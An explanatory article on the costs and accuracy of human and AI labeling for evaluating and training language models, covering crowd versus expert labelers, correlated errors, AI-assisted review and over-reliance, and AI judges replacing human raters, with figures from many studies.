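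Uneven difficulty can cause a shortfall like this. If half of the items are obvious and everyone has to guess on the other half, each labeler is right 75% of the time. A majority vote is no more accurate, however many people vote, because everyone already gets the obvious items right and combining guesses is no better than a single guess.

Labelers can also make the same mistakes. Suppose they are right 90% of the time on four-fifths of the items but only 15% of the time on the rest, where something misleads most people. The average is again 75%. Either five or a thousand labelers would reach about 80%, because a large group gets nearly every ordinary item right and nearly every misleading one wrong. This is close to the DeepMind result, though other mixtures would fit it too.

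*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how much shared errors reduce the value of a group. If the votes of n labelers have a correlation of γ, their vote share is only as stable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

independent labelers. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people are worth about ten. At 0.3, five people are worth 2.3, and no group is worth more than 3.3.

### What a dollar buys

A simple rule compares labelers with different prices and accuracy. Count each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. A labeler with accuracy p then averages 2p − 1. Over n labels, the total grows in proportion to n, but the random noise grows only with the square root of n, so the strength of the evidence is roughly n(2p − 1)². If each label costs c dollars, the value per dollar is

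(2p − 1)² / c

*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) measures the quality of a crowd by its average value of (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a worker labels an item correctly. It proves that the number of labels needed per item to reach a given error rate is inversely proportional to that average. The proof assumes independent errors, equally difficult items and the same pay for every label.

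An expert who is right 75% of the time and charges $50 scores 0.25 / 50, or 0.005. A generalist who is right 60% of the time and charges $1 scores 0.04, eight times as much. The generalist's advantage disappears quickly as accuracy approaches one half:

| Generalist's accuracy | Value per dollar | Generalists needed to match one expert | Their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 11 | $11 |
| 55% | 0.01 | about 45 | $45 |
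| 52% | 0.0016 | about 285 | $285 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough | – |

Under the rule, the generalist and the expert are equally good value when the generalist is right 53.5% of the time. The counts in the table give a figure nearer 55%, because the rule is only approximate for small groups. The rule also undervalues very accurate labelers. *Minority Reports* (2025) derives the exact rate at which a majority's errors shrink as the group grows. For labelers who are right 95% of the time, that rate is about twice what the rule implies.

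Long material lowers the ratio of expert to generalist prices, since every labeler has to read it. If a comparison takes an hour, a generalist might cost $20 and an expert $100. The expert now scores 0.0025 and the generalist 0.002, so the expert is the better buy, although no more accurate than before. In general, an expert who is right 75% of the time is worth up to 6.25 times the price of a generalist who is right 60% of the time. The price ratio is often higher than that for a quick glance at a chat answer, but lower for an hour's reading.

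The rule doesn't account for bias, because squaring removes the sign that shows whether a labeler is better or worse than chance. A labeler who is right 40% of the time gets the same score as one who is right 60% of the time, but adding more labelers who are right 40% of the time makes the majority vote less accurate. Suppose 70% of labelers without legal training prefer the tenant answer that relies on the wrong statute. A majority vote among 11 of them would choose that answer 92% of the time, and a vote among 101 would choose it almost every time.

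Weighting the votes can help when some labelers are careless. Karger and colleagues give more weight to people whose answers match those of other reliable people, and repeat the calculation until the weights stop changing. When many labelers guess, simple majority voting can need far more labels than this method. But if most labelers prefer the wrong statute, the method gives less weight to the few lawyers among them.

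### Experts and crowds in practice

Cheap labels can cost more than their advertised price when many of them are unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to discard the labels from 23 of the 41 workers. If all 41 did equal shares and were paid, the usable labels cost about $93 per 100. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English.

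How much expertise matters depends on the task. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from experts, students and crowdworkers on the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators recorded what the reviewer praised or criticized in each sentence, such as the food or the service. In the harder one, they also marked the exact words. The researchers then trained several models on each group's labels and scored the models out of 100 on a separate test.

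On the easier task, models trained on expert labels scored at most 1.3 points higher than those trained on crowd labels. On the harder task, the gap was 5 to 13 points. Having three crowdworkers label an example cost £0.41, so paying an expert much more would be hard to justify on the easier task.

The comparison probably favors the expert somewhat. One doctoral student revised existing labels using guidelines that experts had refined while creating the test, so the training labels and test answers likely followed similar conventions. Revising also took only several hours, and labeling from scratch would have taken longer.

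Two students in the study marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral", when they should have left it blank. Three students labeled each batch, so if both had worked on the same batch, they would have outvoted the student who understood the instructions.

### More items or more labelers per item?

For an average, such as how often one model beats another, more items are usually better. The variance of the estimated win rate, which measures its uncertainty, is roughly

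(V_items + V_labelers / K) / N

where N is the number of items, K is the number of labelers per item, V_items is how much the true result varies between items, and V_labelers is how much labelers vary on the same item. If the budget pays for B labels in total, N = B/K and the variance becomes

(K · V_items + V_labelers) / B

The uncertainty is lowest when K is 1, meaning each item is judged once. A second opinion on the same item reduces only the labelers' part of the uncertainty, while a new item reduces both parts. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) confirms with real ratings that judging n documents once produces more stable rankings of systems than judging half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tried to predict how a full panel would label emotions from only a few of its votes. In all 15 budget settings, spreading labels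 across more items beat concentrating them on fewer, significantly in 14.

Second opinions make more sense when each item is expensive. If an item costs a dollars to prepare and each label costs c, the best number of labelers per item is about

K = √((V_labelers / V_items) × (a / c))

For a professional task that costs $700 to write and $100 to judge, K is about 2.6 if the two variances are equal. If the developer uses the task to test seven models, the preparation cost per model falls to $100 and K falls to 1. The cost of reading is part of c because each labeler has to read the output. When a model produces long outputs cheaply, the budget is therefore better spent on more items with one label each.

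Training data follows a similar pattern. In *Get Another Label?*, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) added random errors to the labels in 12 datasets and trained models on the results. In one example, when labels were right 60% of the time, relabeling 100 existing items improved the model more than buying new ones. When labels were right 80% of the time and there were only 50 items, buying new ones was better. If preparing an item cost three times as much as labeling it once, five labels per item cost only twice as much in total as one. At 60% accuracy, five labels per item beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

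The best split also depends on the purpose of the measurement. One label per item, for example, can't show whether people disagree about it. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated model comparisons using ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and other subjective material. Around 1,000 labels could be enough to detect a fairly large difference between models, usually with more than ten labelers per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a summary of that work, recommends more items when the goal is to match the majority's answer and more labelers per item when the goal is to capture the range of opinion.

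These simulations treated every label as if it came from a different person. In practice, a strict labeler is strict on every item, and having the same few people judge more items doesn't cancel that out. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), tracked who gave each rating. On the toxic comments, the number of labels needed rose from 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500, depending on the measure. A developer that hires five lawyers for a large test therefore learns more about what those five think than about what lawyers in general would say.

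Many tests are also too small for either choice to help much. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) argues that inconclusive human comparisons often reflect too little data rather than equally good models. A developer needs about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model wins 55% of the time. These would cost about $67,000 at GDPval's $86 for a first grading. Detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900 comparisons, which would cost about $420,000.

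### Which items deserve an expert?

Sending an expert the items on which generalists disagree works for items that are merely difficult, but it misses many of the misleading ones. In the earlier example, labelers are right 90% of the time on most items but only 15% of the time on a misleading fifth. If three labelers judge each item, they split on 29% of the items. But 59% of the wrong verdicts are unanimous, so an expert who saw only the split votes would miss most of the errors.

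Suppose the developer has 1,000 such items and $10,000. Three generalists per item cost $3,000, which leaves enough for 140 expert judgments at $50 each. The developer could use 100 on split votes and 40 on a random sample of unanimous ones. About 17% of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, so the sample should contain about seven errors. If most of them involve legal citations, the developer can send experts more answers that cite statutes.

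An expert adds the most value on items the group usually gets wrong. On the misleading items, a majority vote of three is right only 6% of the time, and an expert who is right 75% of the time costs about $73 per additional correct verdict. On the ordinary items, the majority is already right 97% of the time, so even a perfect expert would cost about $1,800 per additional correct verdict.

Sheng and colleagues found that repeatedly buying more cheap labels for the items with the most mixed votes wasted money on a small group of them. If labelers are right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 looks mixed but is nearly conclusive, while three matching votes are right only 77% of the time. It worked better to choose items based on both how uncertain the votes left the answer and how uncertain a model trained on the data was. Models trained this way averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7%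 when every item got the same number of extra labels. The labeling errors in this experiment were random, though, and the researchers expected real labelers to share some mistakes.

### Splitting a long task

A developer can also make expert work cheaper by dividing it into parts that a generalist can judge. For example, checking whether a quotation matches its source doesn't require a law degree. Small parts are also easier to check against a known answer, which is why Jain and colleagues had people judge sentences rather than whole responses.

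*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of splitting answers into sentences for rating. Six physicians judged 300 answers to patients' questions, rating some as a whole and others sentence by sentence, up to six sentences per answer. Agreement is measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| | Whole answer | By sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 |
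| Agreement on relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Average time per answer | 239 seconds | 460 seconds |

Splitting answers into sentences helped with correctness, which a physician can often judge from one sentence, but hurt with relevance, which depends on the whole answer. Judging every sentence nearly doubled the time, but judging only three gave similar ratings and took about as long as reading the whole answer. The high agreement on correctness may partly reflect how few errors there were, since two physicians who approved everything would have agreed perfectly. Physicians did the judging under both methods, so the study doesn't show that a cheaper labeler could judge the sentences.

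Small error rates add up across many parts. If a labeler wrongly flags 5% of correct parts, a flawless report with 20 parts has a 64% chance of at least one false flag. Taking the majority vote of three independent labelers on each part would reduce that to about 14% but triple the cost.

A more serious problem is an error in how the parts fit together. In the tenant example, one labeler could confirm that the statute exists, another that the answer quotes it accurately, and a third that the tenant rents an apartment. All three would be right, but none would notice that the statute covers only commercial leases. Three votes on each part wouldn't help, since no part contains the mistake. Bologna and colleagues warn that checking medical answers sentence by sentence may similarly miss errors that arise between sentences, such as in dosages.

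Checking every connection in a report would be expensive, because 20 parts form 190 pairs. An expert can usually tell which connections matter, so it is sensible to have generalists check the quotations and figures while the expert checks whether the conclusion follows from them. Suppose an expert at $200 an hour needs three hours to check a report alone. If generalists check the 20 parts for $2 each and the expert then needs only one hour, the cost falls from $600 to $240. The saving is smaller for a contract whose clauses depend on each other, because the expert may still have to read most of it.

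## Does an AI assistant make labelers cheaper or more accurate?

Instead of buying more judgments, a developer can try to speed up each one by showing the labeler an AI model's suggested answer, its criticism of the output or the evidence it found. The person still makes the judgment. If an unaided judgment takes t minutes, checking a suggestion takes v minutes, and the labeler rejects a share d of the suggestions and starts again, this saves labor only when

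v + d·t < t, or v < (1 − d)·t

If a comparison takes an hour unaided and the labeler rejects one suggestion in five, checking a suggestion has to take less than 48 minutes for the assistant to save time. The developer also pays to run the model, but that usually costs little compared with an hour of an expert's time.

A labeler who accepts every suggestion unread passes this test easily, so the saving counts only if accuracy holds up. Accuracy with help is

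a·R + (1 − a)·W

where a is the share of suggestions that are right, R is how often the labeler answers correctly when the suggestion is right, and W is how often when it is wrong. Suppose a labeler working alone is right 80% of the time on every kind of item, and the AI is right 90% of the time. With its suggestions, the labeler is right on 95% of the items the AI gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Accuracy rises from 80% to 89.5%, which looks like a success. But the labeler now catches half as many of the AI's errors as before, and the developer would have done slightly better by using the AI's answers and paying nobody.

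Accepting a suggestion that is wrong is called over-reliance. One cause is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

### Suggestions that saved no time

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label excerpts of about 100 words from community conversations, most of them about Covid vaccination in New York. Labelers chose from 20 themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or the influence of family and friends. They took 54 seconds per excerpt without help and 66 to 91 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama, depending on the model and how the suggestions appeared on the screen. In a second set of conversations, from Boston, suggestions raised the time from 72 seconds to 84.

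The assisted groups also answered an extra question about whether the suggestions were accurate and helpful. That question would have to take 12 seconds in the fastest assisted group and 37 in the slowest to explain the whole difference in time on the New York excerpts. Twelve seconds is believable, but 37 is a long time to pick one of three options. Either way, there is no sign that the suggestions saved time.

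Labelers liked the suggestions, felt more confident, and thought they understood the material better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Unaided groups chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested, while groups who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%. When the interface highlighted the suggested themes in advance, all five people agreed on 38% of them, up from 8%, though here again the higher agreement was not evidence of more careful work.

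The research results would also have changed. Unaided labelers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while labelers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then used each set of labels as the answer key for a test of GPT-4. It scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, where 1 is perfect. The second test mostly measured how closely GPT-4's labels matched its own suggestions. Taking the suggestions from another company's model would only partly solve that problem, because GPT-4's labels and Llama's matched each other more closely than either matched those of unaided people. The difference in scores doesn't prove that the assisted labels were worse, since the themes are partly a matter of interpretation.

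Suggestions can save a little time on more technical labeling. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators marked which words in a sentence describe a situation and who takes part in it. Starting from machine-made labels slightly reduced the time per sentence and produced a wider variety of labels, but annotators marked slightly fewer of the required elements.

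### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues also tested several kinds of help for the people who checked AI-written sentences. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that reached the same verdict.

The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of about five people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain on new ones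 might be smaller.

This division of the work also saves a lot of labor. In the first round, people made about 25 ratings an hour. At 5.5 ratings per sentence, they would need roughly 420 hours to judge every sentence, but only about 60 to judge the 280 uncertain ones. This saving comes from having people rate fewer sentences, before any effect of giving them an assistant.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of assistance on uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of people. The table shows how often individuals were right on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

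| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but cut the odds of a correct answer by more than half when it was wrong. Even a verdict with only a confidence score cut those odds by about 30%. Both drops occurred although the interface warned people that the AI's verdicts could be wrong. Showing two opposing AI arguments side by side avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right. People may have ignored the arguments because they were so long.

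Jain and colleagues found that a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance among people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict. They offered some people a bonus worth a full hour's pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Extra effort did help on the harder items, since the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1% among people working alone.

Every kind of help also made people slower. In a follow-up with quotations, they made 14.8 ratings an hour, down from 25 in the first round. Part of the drop comes from giving them only sentences that the AI was unsure about, which are probably slower to check anyway. At the lower speed, judging the 280 sentences would take about 100 hours instead of 60, which is still far less than 420.

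The follow-up raised the accuracy of the combined system from 89.3% to 91.3%. The quotations may not account for the whole gain, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again and had practiced the task by then. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted people and 90.5% with people who had quotations. The six-point gain in the table is better evidence that quotations help, because the groups it compares worked at the same time and had similar experience.

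Showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, was the worst kind of help, and it got worse with practice. In the later round, people who saw this output were right on 70.0% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 74.1% for unaided people. A developer that keeps the same labelers for months can't assume that an assistant that helped at first still helps.

### Fewer corrections where they matter

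Rishub Jain, co-first author of the DeepMind study, also led two follow-ups with newer models and a wider range of tasks. Combining people with AI helped less in both.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used 1,886 questions on subjects including science, long stories and deception by AI models. GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the main test questions correctly. Sending some of those questions to people raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. On the questions where the model's confidence was lowest, showing people its two likeliest answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People's accuracy rose by 17 points where the model was right and by five points where it was wrong, though the five-point gain could easily be chance.

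The researchers also had the model split questions into smaller ones and give people those on which its confidence was low. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, but people contributed little because the model answered 99.5% of the smaller questions itself. On graduate-level science, accuracy fell by 42 points. Splitting didn't help with deception, because the model divided up the subject of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and none of the smaller questions were about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

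Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks such as spotting lies and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three decided each item by vote. When people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, their accuracy hardly moved, slipping from 62.5% to 61.7%. But this small change hid two large ones. The groups did 7.3 points better on items that Sonnet got right and 16.1 points worse on items it got wrong, where their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of all items, so by the formula above the change is

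0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points

The researchers had tried to prevent this by showing the candidates in random order and hiding the model's confidence. Even so, in a test of lie detection, people who chose from the list picked the right candidate only 11% of the time when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another candidate was right.

In another method, Google's Gemini did most of a task and left the uncertain parts to people. Overall accuracy rose by two points, but corrections fell by a similar amount. Unaided groups recognized 89.7% of the unsafe agent plans that were described in detail, while groups with help recognized 81.2% or 84.9%, depending on the method. The researchers treat all of these results as comparisons between groups rather than proof of cause, because they did not design the study to isolate the effect of the help. They tested Sonnet and Gemini separately from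 the assisted sessions, so a wrong answer in the test wasn't always the advice that people saw.

On 12.7% of the test items, unaided groups were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%. Assistance reduced what people could add to Sonnet's answers by making their mistakes more like the model's. Shi and colleagues also found that people who took much longer did not reliably do better.

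### Programmers and AI reviewers

An assistant can also criticize an output without suggesting a final judgment. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. Contractors added subtle bugs to working code and described each one, so that the faults would be known in advance. They checked their bugs against an AI critic and were supposed to keep only those it missed at least once in three tries. CriticGPT learned from contractors' ratings of its critiques, much as a chatbot learns from ratings of its answers.

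CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors working alone. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique. For bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code, raters preferred the model's critique to the contractor's 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did.

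Other contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's critiques, theirs were no more thorough but included fewer invented bugs, so the contractors contributed mainly by removing those bugs. These results concern the quality of the critiques, not the time they took, so they don't show whether CriticGPT's help saved money.

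CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first labeler had rated "flawless". When it flagged an answer, a second labeler agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, second labelers rated answers from the "flawless" set that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. Still, the result suggests that CriticGPT's flags are a sensible way to choose which accepted judgments to check again.

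The experiment is more than two years old, and current models would probably catch more bugs, but a better critic may not make reviewing faster. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 developers, nearly all working professionals, who reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines with planted faults. Some started without a review, some with a GPT-4 review, and some with a review that listed every planted fault, written by the researchers but presented as the work of an AI.

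| Starting point | Planted faults found (median) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | – |
| GPT-4 review | 50% | No significant saving |
| Complete review | 100% | No significant saving |

GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted faults on average, and developers who started from them found few others. They kept most of what GPT-4 had reported and concentrated on the lines it had marked. As a result, they reported more problems in total, but the extra ones were mostly minor. Developers who started without an AI review commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. Anyone who pays three people to review the same program is partly paying for them to look in different places, and loses some of that benefit when all three start from the same AI review.

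The complete review saved no time because people still had to read each comment and check it against the code. But people using it found twice as many of the planted faults in about the same time, so the labor cost per fault would be roughly half. An AI assistant can therefore be worth paying for even when it doesn't shorten the work, as long as it finds the right faults.

### Law students and 55-page court files

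The best evidence on long documents comes from a court. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first check that the paperwork meets a list of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for this work with judges and attorneys in Los Angeles. For each requirement, GPT-4.1 picked out quotations, and software kept only those it could find in the original files. The assistant then recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a link to the highlighted passage.

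The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned half the work to students with the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases, whose files averaged about 55 pages. Students with the assistant judged requirements correctly 5.3 percentage points more often and worked 25.9% faster, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. For a case with seven requirements, this cuts the time from roughly 5.8 minutes to 4.3 and, at an assumed $100 an hour, the labor cost from $9.60 to $7.10.

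This assistant passes both parts of the accounting test, mostly because the work is finding information. Finding the date of a last payment in 55 pages takes much longer than checking a highlighted sentence that contains it. For that requirement, students with the assistant were 34% faster and made 47% fewer errors. The assistant saved little time where the answer was always in one place. In an earlier experiment that Worledge and colleagues cite, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) found that highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time 206 law students needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time.

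The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but they still over-relied on it, accepting a few mistakes that students working alone would have avoided. On average across the seven requirements, students with the assistant were right about 94% of the time and the assistant alone about 93%, so most of the improvement in accuracy came from following it.

There is little evidence on serious defects, because only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have stopped the case entirely. Students without help caught eight of them, and students with help caught nine. The result is stronger for cases where creditors asked for more money than their complaint allowed. Students with help caught 17 of these 18 errors, and students without help caught 11. Court attorneys might also save less time than the students did, because they already spend only about four minutes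 on a case.

Few studies come as close as these to the work that AI developers buy, and no public study seems to have measured both time and errors for practicing lawyers or physicians who judged long AI outputs with and without an assistant. The professional programmers reviewed short programs, and the law students checked long files against a fixed list written by other people. A labeler judging an open-ended legal answer has to work out what could be wrong with it, including faults the assistant may not have looked for.

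### Evidence before verdicts

The safest of these designs seems to be showing labelers the evidence without the AI's verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about documents with one of three aids: the full document, passages retrieved from it, or an explanation by a language model. They trusted and relied on the AI's answers more when they had the explanation. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) compared two kinds of AI explanation for people assessing reports of illegal online content, a conventional one and one meant to help them weigh the evidence themselves. When the AI was right, people decided faster with the conventional explanation. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell less with the other version, although it did not prevent every kind of mistake.

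Evidence can mislead too, because the AI chooses it. In the tenant example, an assistant could quote the statute accurately but leave out the section that limits it to commercial leases. The labeler would find that the quotation matched the source and might stop checking.

The labeler can also judge first and see the AI's opinion afterward, as Tufano and colleagues recommend for code reviews. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators guess a speaker's characteristics from short texts. The annotators decide before anyone considers the model's output, and a senior expert then reviews selected cases where the two disagree. The company adopted this order partly to avoid anchoring, but the researchers didn't measure how much it helped.

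If labelers judge before seeing the AI's answer, the AI can't save them time on that first judgment, so its benefit is better accuracy. Suppose a comparison takes an hour, labor costs $100 an hour, the labeler and the AI disagree on one item in five, and each disagreement leads to a 15-minute second look. The extra labor then averages three minutes, or $5, per comparison. That is a modest cost, but the second look doesn't catch mistakes that the labeler and the AI share, because it happens only when they disagree.

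## When AI labels replace human ones, what is saved and where do the errors go?

A developer can also use an AI judge instead of people. This saves a few cents per label on short items, but it can save over a hundred dollars per label on long ones, because a language model reads a long report in seconds.

### Prices for people and machines

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had both people and GPT-5.2 label whether German TikTok comments, typically 14 words long, were hostile to immigrants. Six people recruited through Prolific labeled 5,000 comments for $416, and GPT-5.2 labeled nearly 26,000 for $28. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) priced comparisons of chat answers and summaries. Their machine price includes writing the texts as well as judging them.

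| Item | People | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok comment, Hakimi and colleagues | 8.3 cents | 0.1 cents |
| Sentence from a restaurant review, Donhauser and colleagues | about 55 cents for three labels | 0.25 cents at most (self-hosted model) or 36 cents (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Pair of chat answers, Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30, estimated | 1 cent |
| Pair of summaries, Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30, estimated | 1.9 cents |
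| Research report with about 306 criteria, Huang and colleagues | about $159, estimated | 27 cents |

GPT-5.2 Pro is the exception. It costs 36 cents a sentence, about twice as much as a single crowdworker, because it reasons at length before answering and the customer pays for the reasoning. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) found prices from $0.00002 to $0.28 per prediction, a 14,000-fold range. At the top price, finding the dictionary form of every word in a 100-million-word text would cost $28 million.

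Writing the conversations for the synthetic chat pairs cost about $16, while judging the pairs cost $1,053 because the judge voted 32 times on each one. By the listed prices, about three-quarters of the judging cost was for text the judge wrote and a quarter was for text it read. A single vote per pair would have cost about a twentieth of a cent. On average, 92% of the votes on a chat pair matched the majority, so the other 31 votes changed few labels.

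### What the same budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters on either human or synthetic data, with budgets from $100 to $1,000, and also tried $13,000 worth of human data. The human comparisons came from public datasets. For the synthetic data, a small model invented conversations in the voices of randomly chosen characters and wrote two answers to the last message, and a larger model picked the better one. A budget of $1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic chat pairs.

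Each model learned to imitate the winning answers and then to prefer them to the losing ones. The model then answered 2,048 test requests, and another AI judge compared those answers with reference answers to produce a win rate.

Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where the researchers tried both, but spending more on it soon stopped helping. Most of the gain came within a few hundred dollars for chat and within $100 for summaries. When the budget rose to $1,000, one model, Olmo-3-7B, saw its chat win rate fall from 87.6% to 79.4%. The share of its answers that broke off in mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, which could serve as an easily measured warning sign. The researchers suspect that more examples from one small writer model and one judge add little that is new.

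More human data kept improving the models, but slowly. With 10,000 pairs, costing $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result on chat for two of the three models. It never matched the best synthetic result on summaries, and a small amount of human data even made summaries worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of its summary comparisons before any training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and 53% after 12,000 pairs, which would cost $15,600.

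For summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, splitting the money between human and synthetic data worked less well than using either alone. The summaries won 52% to 56% of comparisons with mixtures costing $13,000, 59% with human data alone, and 72% with synthetic data alone.

The $13,000 figure depends heavily on the assumed price of a human comparison, $1.30. That price comes from a 2022 project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers from a model, and it covers labor only. Prices between $1.00 and $1.60 left the conclusions unchanged. But chat comparisons can cost as little as 10 cents, according to Liu and colleagues. At that price, 10,000 comparisons would cost $1,000, and human data would outperform AI labels on chat for two of the models at the same budget. At $8 each, the price of comparing research reports, 10,000 comparisons would cost $80,000.

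The datasets in the experiment also differ in more than who judged the answers. The models imitated the winning answers, and the texts in the human summary dataset date from 2020, so the human-trained models may have lost partly because they copied older writing. One of the human chat datasets used Reddit votes as a stand-in for preferences, and training on it made every model worse.

One AI judge chose the training answers and another scored the results, so the two could share a bias that people don't have, although they came from different companies. The scoring judge agreed with two of the researchers on 72% and 76% of 50 chat comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 80%. Fifty comparisons are too few to rule out a modest bias toward models trained on AI labels. The experiment used chat answers and summaries of Reddit posts, which ordinary readers can judge, so it can't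 show whether an AI judge could replace a lawyer. It also can't show whether much larger models would level off at the same point.

The TikTok study is a cleaner test of who should do the labeling, because people and GPT-5.2 labeled the same comments. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small language models to sort comments, using 3,800 labels from either source. The models trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, or slightly better, even though human judgments served as the answer key. With all of GPT-5.2's labels, three of the four beat their human-trained versions at about a tenth of the cost. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that AI models agreed with human annotators about as much as the annotators agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with the annotators less.

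### A few human labels that steer millions

AI labels helped Liu and colleagues much less. They built the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models from 40 million public comparisons. In a test on an early version of this collection, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve their initial reward model.

The method uses people to find where the reward model is weak. Labelers check a set of pairs, and a reward model trained on AI-labeled pairs predicts their verdicts. For each pair it gets wrong, software finds up to eight similar ones in the unchecked pool. Several language models label those, using similar human-verified pairs as examples, and the cycle repeats. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs, only some of them checked by people.

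The rest of the work involved no people. The filters included the best reward model so far and one trained only on human-verified pairs. Language models relabeled pairs where the existing label conflicted with the best reward model's output. The researchers kept 26 million pairs and rejected 14 million. Adding some of the rejected pairs back with their labels reversed raised the best model's average test score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the rejects had the wrong winner.

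In a test of a single round, filtering new pairs with AI alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI labelers similar human-verified examples was worth 0.9 points. Another test varied what the people had to work with:

| What labelers had | Gain over a starting score of 71.0 |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
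| The same, with search engines, AI tools and a strict procedure | 3.2 |

The same labelers worked on a different batch of pairs each time, and the change of batch could account for differences of up to 0.6 points, so the smallest gain may be noise. Most of the value of human labeling came from checking, so a developer that buys quick, unaided human comparisons might gain little over AI labels.

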